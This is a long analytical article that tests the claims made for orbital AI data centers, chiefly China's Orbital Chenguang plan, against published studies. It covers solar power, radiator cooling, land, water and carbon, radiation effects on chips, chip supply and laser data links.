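Larger radiators are in development elsewhere in Beijing. On 30 October the city's space computing innovation center in Haidian named a flexible radiator of about 100 square meters one of the year's top ten results, 金融界 reports. A pump circulates a coolant that boils as it absorbs heat from the electronics and condenses in the radiator, so each kilogram carries far more heat than it would by only getting warmer. At 500 watts per square meter, such a radiator could shed about 50 kilowatts, and four 50-kilowatt satellites would meet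 the power target for 2027. The center's top ten list does not mention a flight test.

The second satellite would also have to run at full power for weeks, preferably including a shadow season, and outsiders would have to be able to examine its temperatures and error rates. Its specific power should be well above 15 watts per kilogram, because otherwise a gigawatt station would be too heavy to be practical. Two satellites would be more informative than one, since they could split a job between them or test a docking joint.

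Chenguang-1 began its first public service four months after launch. If the second-generation satellite takes as long, it would have to launch by the end of August 2027 to finish its tests before the first constellation is due.

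## Testing the claims about sunlight, cooling, land and carbon

Supporters of computing in orbit promise sunlight around the clock, free cooling, no use of land or water, and no carbon emissions. The sunlight claim is nearly true. Cooling is possible, but it takes square kilometers of hardware. An orbital data center could be much cleaner than one running on China's power grid, though it would not be carbon-free.

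Cheng Bin, the Tsinghua aerospace researcher, told the Beijing Daily in July 2026 that space has two great natural advantages, "unlimited energy" from the Sun and a "cold store" at minus 269 degrees Celsius. Cheng added that data centers on the ground compete with people for land and water. Yu Guobin, the official who disclosed the national feasibility study, called computing in space a "zero-carbon" alternative, according to Xinhua. Zhang Shancong claimed in the Beijing News that the radiator on Chenguang-1 can shed 500 watts per square meter, which is narrower and easier to test than the other claims.

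The idea also has academic support. In *The development of carbon-neutral data centres in space*, Aili, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that orbit combines abundant solar power with deep space as "a giant cold heat sink".

### Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. At ground level, it delivers about 1,000 watts at noon on a clear day, but the average is far lower because of night, clouds and low sun.

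The Beijing Daily says the dawn-dusk orbit has sunlight 24 hours a day, which is true for about nine months of the year. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, the boundary between day and night moves away from the satellite's path around one solstice, and the satellite then passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the standard formula for these passes. At an altitude of 750 kilometers, the formula gives a shadow season of about 80 days, with up to 18 minutes of shadow per orbit. Over a full year, the satellite is in sunlight about 97% of the time.

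A gigawatt station would need about 300 megawatt-hours of usable battery capacity to keep working through its longest pass in Earth's shadow. It could instead switch off its chips in shadow and lose about 3% of its yearly output, but the hardware would cool down and warm up some 1,150 times a year.

A higher orbit has a shorter shadow season. At 1,000 kilometers, the formula still gives a season of about eight weeks, with passes through shadow lasting up to 13 minutes, although *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) assumes unbroken sunlight at that altitude. The season disappears only at about 1,400 kilometers, where radiation is much stronger.

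Manufacturers rate solar panels under light of 1,000 watts per square meter, so a panel rated at one kilowatt would average about 1.3 kilowatts in this orbit, or roughly 11,600 kilowatt-hours a year. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, assumes that a panel at a good site on the ground averages 28% to 32% of its rating, or 2,450 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a year for a one-kilowatt panel. A new panel in orbit therefore produces between four and five times as much.

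The advantage shrinks as the panels age. Forethought assumes that the cheap silicon cells on commercial satellites lose 8% of their power each year, which leaves 66% after five years. Over those five years, a panel in orbit produces on average about three and a half times as much power as one in the desert. Specialized space cells last far longer but cost much more.

Some published figures overstate the advantage of solar power in orbit. NSDPI repeats a claim that a panel in orbit produces eight times as much energy as one on the ground, which holds only for a site that gets little more than half as much sunlight as a desert. The same report cites the startup investor Y Combinator for the claim that 95% of solar energy is lost on the way to Earth. That is far too high, because the atmosphere removes only about a quarter when the sky is clear and the Sun is overhead.

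At 30% efficiency, a square meter of panel in orbit yields 408 watts, so one gigawatt takes about 2.5 square kilometers of panels before any losses. That efficiency is realistic, because Gaalema and colleagues list the newest panels on the International Space Station at 407 watts per square meter. But the cheaper silicon panels planned for SpaceX's next Starlink satellites yield about 196 watts per square meter, according to Forethought's figures, so a gigawatt would take 5.1 square kilometers.

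Turyshev's estimate is similar, at 5,640 square meters for each megawatt that reaches the computers, or 5.6 square kilometers for a gigawatt. That includes extra area to make up for losses in the wiring and power converters, the power used by pumps and other equipment, and the aging of the cells.

Orbit reduces the need for both panels and batteries, and the reduction in batteries may matter more. In Forethought's model, a ground site that supplies one kilowatt day and night from solar power alone needs 4.6 kilowatts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries, enough for more than three days. A station in a dawn-dusk orbit needs less than one kilowatt-hour of batteries for the same load. This is the best physical argument for the project, although a ground site with a grid connection or a gas turbine can avoid most of those batteries too.

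### Why cold space is not a cold room

A hot object in a cold room cools mainly because air touches it, warms up and moves away. Orbit has almost no air, and a vacuum is a very good insulator, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. So a satellite can lose heat only by emitting infrared radiation.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

power = emissivity × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

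Power is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates heat, on a scale from 0 to 1. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

A radiator's cooling power depends much more on its own temperature and area than on the extreme cold of space. At 27°C and with an emissivity of 0.9, a radiator emits about 413 watts per square meter and absorbs only a few millionths of a watt per square meter from the background radiation of deep space. If the sky were at minus 100°C, far warmer than the "cold store", the radiator would still keep 89% of its cooling power.

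At Zhang's 500 watts per square meter, a gigawatt station would need two square kilometers of radiator. If the figure counts only one face of the panel, the radiation law gives a surface temperature of about 41°C, which suits cooling computer chips. If it counts both faces, each emits 250 watts per square meter and the surface is at about minus 9°C. A radiator that cold would be larger than the chips require, so it seems more likely that the figure counts one face.

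These figures leave out the heat that a radiator absorbs. Turyshev subtracts it directly:

power = area × (heat emitted per square meter − heat absorbed per square meter)

Direct sunlight is the largest source of outside heat. Fresh white radiator paint absorbs about 9% of it, or 122 watts per square meter. A face at 41°C would shed about 375 watts per square meter instead of 500, and the station would need almost 2.7 square kilometers of radiating surface. If the paint darkened in orbit until it absorbed 20%, the area would rise to 4.4 square kilometers. Engineers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun, which is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays in nearly the same direction.

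Radiators also absorb infrared from the Earth, which emits roughly 240 watts per square meter. White paint doesn't prevent this, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. At an altitude of 750 kilometers, a radiator face at right angles to the ground absorbs about 50 watts per square meter, and one facing straight down absorbs about 170.

Forethought's calculation slightly understates this effect because its formula treats white paint as reflecting most of the Earth's infrared. With that corrected, a panel radiating from both sides at 20°C sheds about 585 watts per square meter instead of 633, or somewhat less if both sides receive infrared from the Earth. The correction is too small to change Forethought's conclusion that cooling is manageable.

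The table shows how quickly the required surface area shrinks as the radiator gets hotter. The values are for a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 that receives 50 watts per square meter from the Earth and no direct sunlight.

| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter | Heat shed after absorption | Radiating surface for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 377 W | 327 W | 3.1 km² |
| 41°C | 497 W | 447 W | 2.2 km² |
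| 60°C | 629 W | 579 W | 1.7 km² |
| 80°C | 794 W | 744 W | 1.3 km² |
| 97°C | 958 W | 908 W | 1.1 km² |

A radiator panel that emits heat from both faces needs half the area of one that emits from a single face. Turyshev also accounts for parts of the satellite that block the radiator's view of the sky, and estimates that it needs 2,500 square meters per megawatt, or 2.5 square kilometers for a gigawatt.

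The last row shows the temperature that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has used to argue that cooling is easy. Musk claimed that AI chips "are designed to operate" at 370 kelvins, or 97°C, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). Van Berkel calculates that a 40-kilowatt satellite at that temperature would need a panel of just 19 square meters, and considers passive cooling plausible up to 100 kilowatts. The calculation leaves out absorbed heat and sets the radiator at the same temperature as the chips, which is impossible in practice.

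### From the chip to the radiator

Heat moves only from a warmer place to a cooler one, so the temperature must drop at each step from the chip to the radiator. The heat passes from the transistors through the chip's package into a metal cold plate, where a liquid picks it up. A pump sends the liquid to the radiator, where tubes and fins spread the heat over the surface. Forethought estimates that modern chips slow themselves down at about 83 to 85°C and that the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler, which limits it to roughly 40 to 60°C.

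Engineers can reduce the temperature lost in the loop by pumping faster, but the pumping power rises steeply. Carrying away one megawatt with water that warms by 20 degrees takes 12 liters a second. Pumping that much water would take about 4 kilowatts, at a pressure drop of 2 bar and a pump efficiency of 60%. Halving the warming would require twice as much water and roughly four times the pressure drop, which would raise the pumping power to about 32 kilowatts. The long pipes in a station with square kilometers of radiator would add to the pressure drop.

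*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of such a loop. Each computing node would shed about 2 kilowatts of heat through a 2-by-3-meter radiator weighing about 5 kilograms, while the electronics stay at about 80°C. That is about 333 watts per square meter of panel, a third less than Zhang's figure, so running the electronics hot is not enough by itself to make a radiator small.

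Chips that could tolerate more heat would help, but they would also waste more power. Gaalema and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's Rubin chip would use 0.204 joules per token, the short piece of text a language model processes at a time, with coolant at 35°C. At 60°C it would use 0.274 joules, or 34% more, largely because hot transistors leak current and need a higher voltage.

That increase cancels the benefit. If the radiator is as warm as the coolant, going from 35 to 60°C cuts the area needed per watt by 27%, but the station has 34% more watts to shed for the same work. The radiator ends up almost the same size, and the station needs a third more solar panels. Their figures extrapolate from one published operating point at 45°C, so the exact balance is uncertain, but they suggest that the best coolant temperature is well below the maximum a chip can survive. *Operations, Maintenance,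 and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives longer chip life as another reason to keep chips cool.

The better reply to the weight objection is that radiators could be made much lighter. Forethought estimates that the space station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while thin carbon-fiber panels could shed about 175 at 20°C and 360 at 40°C, including the weight of pipes and pumps. For a gigawatt, that would cut the radiator's mass from 77,000 tonnes to between 2,800 and 5,700. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram, but nobody has flown a radiator this light at anywhere near the required size.

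Small debris could reduce the weight saving. The expected number of punctures grows in proportion to area and time, so if a 1,000-square-meter radiator has a 10% chance of at least one puncture in five years, a radiator of two square kilometers would have about 210 on average over the same period. The station would need many separate cooling loops, with valves to isolate a leak. Turyshev therefore allows 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter for a complete radiator, compared with Forethought's 2.4 to 3.6.

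Gaalema and colleagues propose eliminating the separate radiator. Each of their panels, about 1.7 meters on each side, has solar cells on the front, a one-kilowatt computer in the middle and a radiating surface on the back. A sealed layer of water boils at the chips and condenses across the panel, which spreads the heat without a pump. The design works because solar cells yield about 370 watts per square meter, and the back can radiate that much heat at about 22°C. The cheaper cells they prefer would warm the back to about 35°C. A gigawatt would take 2.9 square kilometers of these panels.

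This design is the most persuasive answer to the claim that cooling makes orbital data centers impossible. But it depends on custom versions of nearly every component, and it spreads the chips over thousands of panels. Orbital Chenguang's centralized design would put the chips close together, so it would still have to move the heat a long way.

Forethought reports that the most efficient operators on the ground, such as Google and Meta, spend only about 7% to 10% of their electricity on cooling, so even "free cooling" in orbit could save them no more than that share.

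### Land and water

Putting data centers in orbit saves land. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers on the ground would occupy 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, or 50 to 100 per gigawatt. Almost all of that land would be used to generate power, since the computer buildings are small. An orbital system still needs factories, launch sites and ground stations, but these would take up far less land.

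Land for data centers is scarcer in Beijing than in China as a whole. The western provinces in the "East Data, West Computing" program have plenty of wind and sun, and large deserts where a solar farm competes with few other users for land. The land saved by moving a data center to orbit is therefore worth most where land is expensive, but a ground operator would be least likely to build a gigawatt of solar panels there.

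Water is a more serious local problem. Many data centers evaporate water for cooling, and northern China is short of it. Aili and colleagues estimate that American data centers consumed nearly 620 billion liters in 2019, about 0.14% of the national total. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in capacity would raise the share to about 14%. This contradicts Forethought's argument that the share would remain relatively small after such an increase.

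The data center industry could grow without using water at that rate, however. Such estimates usually include the water that power stations consume, and wind and solar farms need very little. Operators can also cool their servers with sealed loops and dry air coolers, though this uses somewhat more electricity. An orbital station would use no water for cooling once it was running, but a data center in a desert with dry coolers would use almost none and would not need to be launched.

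### Carbon from the factory to re-entry

A solar-powered satellite emits no carbon dioxide while it computes. Making it, launching it and letting it burn up at the end of its life all cause emissions, so a fair comparison divides those emissions by the electricity it uses over its lifetime. The usual unit is grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, in which other greenhouse gases are counted as the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming.

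*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the carbon emissions of a five-year mission. Making a Falcon 9 rocket that reuses its first stage 20 times and burning its fuel emits about 35.5 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilogram of payload. Re-entry adds 16.2, mostly because the heat makes nitrogen in the air react with oxygen, for a total of 51.7. If the rocket discarded its first stage after one flight but carried the same payload, the paper's formula would give about 75.

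They concluded that solar power with batteries causes emissions of 34 grams per kilowatt-hour on the ground and 66 in orbit, or 52 if SpaceX's larger Starship launches the equipment. The batteries account for all of orbit's higher total. The panels alone come to 14 grams on the ground and 7.5 in orbit, because a panel in orbit gets more sunlight.

That result does not apply to a dawn-dusk orbit. The calculation adds the full emissions of battery storage to every kilowatt-hour, as if all the electricity passed through a battery. At 750 kilometers only about 3% would need to, and the orbital figure would drop from 66 grams to about 9. The ground figure would also fall, but by much less, because a solar-only data center on the ground needs its batteries every night.

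A rocket has to lift the rest of the satellite as well as its power supply, though. At 51.7 kilograms of emissions per kilogram launched, launching and burning up a copy of Chenguang-1 would emit about 21 tonnes. Spread over five years at its full 6 kilowatts, that is 79 grams per kilowatt-hour, excluding manufacture. The figure would fall to 12 grams for a station that produced 100 watts per kilogram. At about 35 watts per kilogram, more than twice Chenguang-1's level, emissions from launch and re-entry alone would equal the 34 grams per kilowatt-hour of ground solar power.

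*Orbital AI Computing* (Sarwar, Jiang and Chen, 2026) applies the same method to a real AI server, Nvidia's DGX H100, and gets 162 to 198 grams. Its launch and re-entry emissions work out to 173 kilograms for each kilogram carried on a Falcon 9, over three times what Ohs and colleagues found with that method. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its result is best treated as a high estimate.

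| Power supply | Grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh |
|---|---|
| Solar with batteries on the ground (Ohs and colleagues) | 34 |
| Solar with batteries in orbit (Ohs and colleagues) | 52–66 |
| AI server in orbit (Sarwar and colleagues) | 162–198 |
| Copies of Chenguang-1, launch and re-entry only | 79 |
| Station with 100 W/kg, launch and re-entry only | 12 |
| China's average grid | about 530 |

Even the highest orbital figure is well below the Chinese grid's, which still relies heavily on coal. A gigawatt data center on average Chinese grid power would cause about 4.6 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year. At 66 grams per kilowatt-hour, an orbital one would cause about 0.6 million, and a ground center with its own solar panels and batteries about 0.3 million. Yu's comparison therefore favors orbit over the existing grid, but a new data center in western China could also use wind and solar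 power.

Forethought estimates that building and replacing an orbital system emits 20 to 45 times less carbon than running a data center on gas, but only two to five times less than running one on solar with some gas as backup. It says a fully renewable data center on the ground would be cleaner than either.

The climate consultancy Carbone 4 reached a less favorable result in its carbon analysis for ASCEND, a feasibility project funded by the European Commission and led by the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space. Carbone 4's *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* attributes more than 70% of an orbital data center's footprint to putting it into orbit. To cut emissions significantly, the project would need a launcher that emits 90% less carbon per kilogram of payload over its whole life. ASCEND's partners included rocket and satellite companies that would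 have gained from a positive answer, which makes this demanding condition somewhat more credible.

The studies differ mainly in their assumptions about how heavy the satellites will be and how clean the rockets are, and in the kind of ground data center they use for comparison. Most also leave something out. Sarwar and colleagues, for example, count the manufacture of the chips but not the server's casing, power equipment and assembly, which they say could add as much as 20% to 30%. The assumed length of service also affects the results. Forethought assumes that orbital equipment is replaced after five years but spreads the cost of a ground building over twenty.

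### Pollution that carbon figures leave out

Rockets release soot directly into the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and lasts much longer than it would near the ground. Forethought considers the effect negligible at today's launch rates but potentially important with thousands of large launches. Methane-fueled rockets make less soot than most older types. Solid-fuel rockets such as Kinetica-1 also release chlorine compounds and aluminum oxide particles.

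Satellites produce aluminum oxide when they burn up. Ohs and colleagues excluded it from their totals because nobody has a reliable way to convert its effects into CO₂. Van Berkel describes a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration simulation in which about 10,000 tonnes of material re-enter the atmosphere each year. In the simulation, the particles gathered at heights of 10 to 30 kilometers, away from the tropics, and changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 degrees.

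The simulation also produced a weaker ozone hole in spring. But Ohs and colleagues cite other research finding that the particles damage the ozone layer, so it is uncertain whether they help or harm it overall.

A gigawatt station that produced 100 watts per kilogram would weigh 10,000 tonnes. If its parts lasted five years, about 2,000 tonnes would re-enter the atmosphere each year. Sixteen such stations would account for 32,000 tonnes a year, more than three times the amount in the simulation. At Chenguang-1's power per kilogram, a single gigawatt station would exceed the simulated amount, with about 13,000 tonnes re-entering each year.

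Designers cannot easily solve this by changing how satellites burn up. NASA requires a re-entering object to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone, which favors satellites that vaporize completely. But *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that a satellite that is safer for people below may leave more material in the atmosphere. Forethought's alternative is to move dead satellites to a higher "graveyard" orbit, where a gigawatt station would add 10,000 tonnes of abandoned hardware every five years.

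## Chips, data links and the computing work that suits orbit

Besides power and cooling, a data center in orbit needs enough chips that can survive radiation, and data links fast enough for its work. Radiation looks manageable for a system that answers users' requests, and so do the links, at least for text. Both are much harder problems when training a large model. For a Chinese company, chip supply may be a tighter limit than radiation or data links.

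### How radiation harms a chip

Fast protons and heavier particles pass through electronics in orbit and leave trails of electric charge. A trail can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or disturb a signal long enough to produce a wrong result. The chip is unharmed and works normally afterwards. More rarely, a particle sets off a short circuit called latch-up, which can destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Radiation also ages chips, because charge builds up in their insulating layers over the years until transistors leak or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads.

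AI chips are vulnerable to faults because many of their parts share work. According to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of AI accelerators for satellites, one fault in the unit that schedules the work can corrupt the results of many processing units or freeze the chip. The study cites a memory chip in geostationary orbit with about 4.7 bit flips per billion bits a day, or 37 a day for each gigabyte.

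Many bit flips do no harm, because a neural network can absorb a small error in one of its billions of numbers, but others ruin the answer. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into running language models and found that the damage depended on the model's design, its size and the difficulty of the task.

Protecting against errors takes extra memory or power. Error-correcting memory typically stores eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, so it needs an eighth more memory. Running a calculation on three processors and taking the majority answer catches far more errors, but it triples power use, so designers reserve it for critical functions.

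Shielding adds weight. Google's researchers assume the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, which weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A server enclosed in a box of that thickness, with the box measuring half a meter on each side, would need about 40 kilograms of shielding, a tenth of Chenguang-1's mass. If every eight-card server in a million-card station had its own box, the boxes would weigh 5,000 tonnes. A good design would need much less shielding, because the station's structure, coolant and neighboring servers also stop particles. Thicker shielding is not always better, since particles that hit a shield can knock loose new ones.

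### Beam tests and flights

Google has published the most detailed radiation test of a data center AI chip. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe putting a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, in a proton beam while it ran a language model and other programs. They expect a shielded chip in a low sun-synchronous orbit to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year life. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently at doses up to 15,000.

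Aging is therefore unlikely to be what ends a chip's service. Temporary errors were more common:

| Event | Average dose between events | Average time between events in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads per chip | 41 days |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads per chip | 107 days |
| Crash traced to the host computer's processor | 450 rads per host | 3 years |

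At one request a second, a wrong result every 41 days is roughly one bad answer in three million. Google's researchers consider that rate probably acceptable for answering requests, but they are less sure about training.

The beam contained only protons, so it did not reproduce the heavier cosmic particles that are most likely to cause latch-up. Orbital Chenguang plans to operate at 700 to 800 kilometers, where there is somewhat more radiation than at the 650 kilometers in Google's design, and Chinese chips may react differently. Still, results for other commercial chips are broadly similar. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* cites NASA tests in which graphics processors (GPUs) survived 6,000 rads but needed occasional restarts. *Space AI* (2025) describes tests of Nvidia's small Jetson Nano, which kept working under moderate radiation but performed worse.

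Flights have so far produced less data on errors than the beam tests did. The American startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a standard data center chip, into orbit in November 2025. The chip ran Google's Gemma model and trained a very small language model on Shakespeare, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). This shows that the chip can work in space, but not how often it makes errors there.

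Google launched its own test satellite on 1 October 2026 to see how the four TPUs on board cope with radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response, a haiku, on 30 October. The satellite runs one chip at a time, for 15 to 20 minutes before a pause to cool down, so it will take a while to collect useful error statistics.

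The best Chinese evidence on computing hardware in orbit comes from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT). *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on two Raspberry Pi computers and two of Huawei's Atlas 200 DK AI boards flown on a small satellite at about 490 kilometers. Over several months, the team saw no radiation errors, but overheating stopped the work twice. They conclude that heat and energy are more urgent problems than radiation in low orbit. That is convincing for small boards at that height, but a large chip at 750 kilometers is a much bigger target for radiation.

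A Beijing company called Zhongke Tiansuan, which is separate from BUPT's Tiansuan constellation, has the longer record in orbit. Its Aurora 1000 computer had worked there for more than 1,000 days by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space*. The company used industrial-grade chips and handled errors and crashes with backup circuits, error correction and automatic recovery.

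### Parts that nobody can replace

Technicians can replace failed chips in a data center on the ground, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that impractical in space. Their simplest solution is to launch spares. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, 77% would be left after five years, so an operator that needed a million working chips at the end would have to launch about 1.3 million.

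Turyshev measures an orbital data center by the computing it delivers over its life rather than by the rated performance of its chips. Radiation reduces that total because error correction and repeated work take up some of the chips' time, and early failures shorten the period in which they earn money.

Designers of orbital data centers commonly assume a life of five years. Many operators on the ground replace their AI chips after a similar time because the technology improves so fast, but they keep the building, power supply and cooling plant for the next set. Unless robots can change the servers, an orbital operator has to discard its solar panels and radiators along with the old chips.

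### Finding a million chips

Orbital Chenguang would need about a million AI cards for each gigawatt station, and 200,000 more each year to replace them on a five-year cycle. Chinese space companies have so far worked on a much smaller scale. Zhongke Tiansuan wants 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs in orbit by 2030, according to Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026). That would be 1% of the cards in one Orbital Chenguang station. Zhongke Tiansuan planned to test its next computer, the Aurora 5000, in orbit during 2026, with a GPU meant to rival Nvidia's 2022 H100. Chenguang-1 also carries a Chinese server.

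These companies have good reason to buy Chinese hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has changed the limits several times and has sometimes allowed sales of particular Nvidia chips, so a buyer can't count on a steady supply for ten years. Older American rules also block almost all exports of satellite parts and radiation-hardened electronics to China.

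The limits on machinery may matter more in the long run, because they hold back Chinese factories. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese output has very probably grown since. But a single gigawatt station would need 200,000 chips each year just for replacements, and sixteen stations would need 3.2 million.

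Without the newest chipmaking machines, Chinese factories also struggle to make chips as efficient as the best foreign ones. A chip that uses twice the power for the same work raises the electricity bill on the ground, but in orbit it needs twice the area of solar panels and radiators, all of which a rocket has to lift.

A computing card sent into orbit can't be used in a data center on the ground, where technicians could repair it, move it to other work or sell it second-hand. Sending it up makes sense if it would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity. American companies often cite slow grid connections as a reason to look to space, but China has plenty of power in its western provinces and too few advanced chips. For at least the next few years, the chip shortage is a stronger argument against Orbital Chenguang's timetable than radiation is.

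### How fast the links are

Lasers carry far more data than the radio links on most satellites. In January 2026 a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute sent data from its AIRSAT-02 satellite to the ground at 120 gigabits per second, twice the satellite's earlier speed, after changing only its software. 虎嗅 reports that the longest unbroken transmission lasted 108 seconds and carried 12.656 terabits, or about 1.6 terabytes. NASA had reached 200 gigabits per second with its TBIRD satellite in 2023.

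| Link | Rate in one direction, gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Radio uplink to BUPT's satellites | less than 0.001 |
| Commercial laser links between satellites | 1–100 |
| AIRSAT-02 to the ground | 120 |
| TBIRD to the ground | 200 |
| Laser Starcom's link between two Chinese satellites | 400 |
| Google's laser link on a laboratory bench | 800 |
| One Nvidia Blackwell chip to its neighbors in a rack | 7,200 |
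| Google's target for each link between satellites | about 10,000 |

So AIRSAT-02's link to the ground has one-sixtieth of the capacity that a single Blackwell chip has for talking to the chips around it.

Distance is the main limit on how fast satellites can exchange data by laser. The beam spreads as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the light that reaches the receiver to a quarter. At 5,000 kilometers the beam is at least 190 meters wide, and a 10-centimeter telescope catches less than two millionths of a watt. The fastest equipment needs over a hundred times as much. Google therefore wants to fly 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometers across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. It plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the lasers, according to 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026).

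Orbital Chenguang's docked stations would avoid the problem by using cables. Gaalema and colleagues propose the same for their single large satellite, where half a meter of copper would carry 800 gigabits per second between panels. The centralized design gains this advantage only once the docking works. The first constellation will have to rely on lasers or keep each job on one satellite.

Clouds block laser links to the ground, so an operator needs ground stations in several climates, even with the relay satellites in Orbital Chenguang's plan.

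### Sorting the work

The three main kinds of computing place very different demands on this hardware.

| Work | Traffic with the ground | Connections between chips | Result of an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing data collected in space | Less than without it | Usually within one satellite | A missed or false detection |
| Answering requests from users | Small for text, large for video | Within one satellite or a tight group for large models | One wrong answer |
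| Training a large model | Large, but mostly at the start and end | Very fast and almost constant | Can damage the finished model |

Processing satellite data in orbit has the strongest case today because the data is already there. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, and an ordinary imaging satellite spends much of its limited radio time sending down pictures of them. The European satellite Φsat-1 used a neural network to find and discard cloudy images before transmission. Three-Body's gamma-ray burst model shrinks its data even more. It also delivers a result in seconds instead of hours, which helps astronomers point other telescopes at a burst before it fades.

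For the near future, Li and colleagues would put urgent tasks and those that save bandwidth on satellites, and leave training, checking and long-term storage on the ground. One reason is the slow radio uplink to their own satellites, which runs at tens to hundreds of kilobits per second during four to six passes a day of about ten minutes each. Sending up one complete image-recognition program would take 10.7 hours of transmission, spread over about two weeks. Sending only the changes helps, but it would not be enough for a large new AI model.

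A satellite that processes data in orbit and discards some of it can lose something that later turns out to be important. Faster lasers also weaken the case for processing in orbit, because a satellite with AIRSAT-02's link could send 1.6 terabytes of raw images to the ground for analysis in under two minutes.

This work is too small to fill Orbital Chenguang's stations, which is the larger difficulty for the company. If 10,000 imaging satellites each needed a computer as powerful as Chenguang-1's, together they would use 60 megawatts, or 6% of the capacity of a single one-gigawatt station.

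### Answering requests from the ground

Companies that expect AI requests to move into orbit next have several good arguments. Liu Yaoqi, the head of Zhongke Tiansuan, told Xinhua that satellite images would come first, then communications, and then AI services for things like drones and ships. *Space-CIM* (2026), a study of chips for satellites with limited cooling, also puts on-orbit processing first and data-center-scale computing later. Investors are already funding the later step. Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that Nvidia joined a $250 million funding round for Starcloud, which wants to answer AI requests in orbit.

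Requests are easy to divide among satellites. If one satellite fails halfway through an answer, another can start again, and the user loses a few seconds. Text also takes little bandwidth. A full gigawatt would produce about 4.9 billion tokens a second at the 0.204 joules per token that Gaalema and colleagues estimated for Nvidia's Rubin chip. At roughly four bytes per token, the output would be 157 gigabits per second, so two links like AIRSAT-02's could carry all the answers. Long prompts, images and video would need many more links.

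The delay is also tolerable for most uses. Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, calculated that a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to reach a dawn-dusk orbit and return for a user directly below the orbit. For a user a quarter of the way around the world, the round trip takes about 80 milliseconds through low relay satellites and 520 through geostationary ones. A person chatting with an AI would barely notice 80 milliseconds, but an AI agent that consulted a computer on the ground 200 times in a row at that distance would lose 16 seconds with low relays and 104 with geostationary ones.

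Troch and colleagues studied two ways to split a model that is too large for one satellite, both common on the ground. In the simpler method, one satellite processes the prompt and sends the intermediate data to another, which generates the answer. For a long prompt of 32,000 tokens, that data comes to 12.6 gigabytes, which takes one second to send at 100 gigabits per second and an eighth of a second at 800. Distance hardly matters, since an extra 1,000 kilometers adds only 3 milliseconds.

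The other method divides every layer of the model between two satellites, so data has to cross between them twice per layer for each new token. A model with 94 layers makes 188 crossings. When the satellites are 100 kilometers apart, these crossings take 63 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 16 tokens a second even if the link has unlimited bandwidth. To reach 100 tokens a second with no more than a tenth of the time spent on communication, the satellites would have to stay within about one to three kilometers of each other.

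The calculation assumes that each satellite can power and cool a full rack of Nvidia chips, which no satellite has yet done. Computing services in orbit are still tiny. BUPT's computing cloud had handled hundreds of jobs by the end of August, according to Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026). The cloud produces 10 tokens per joule on Chinese hardware, about twice the Rubin estimate. But small models use much less energy per token than large ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of which chip is better.

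Heat also interrupts the work. When Li and colleagues ran a small model that interprets images, the device went from 45°C to its shutdown temperature of 55°C in 48 seconds. The satellite completed most requests when its software saved progress before each shutdown, but none with ordinary software.

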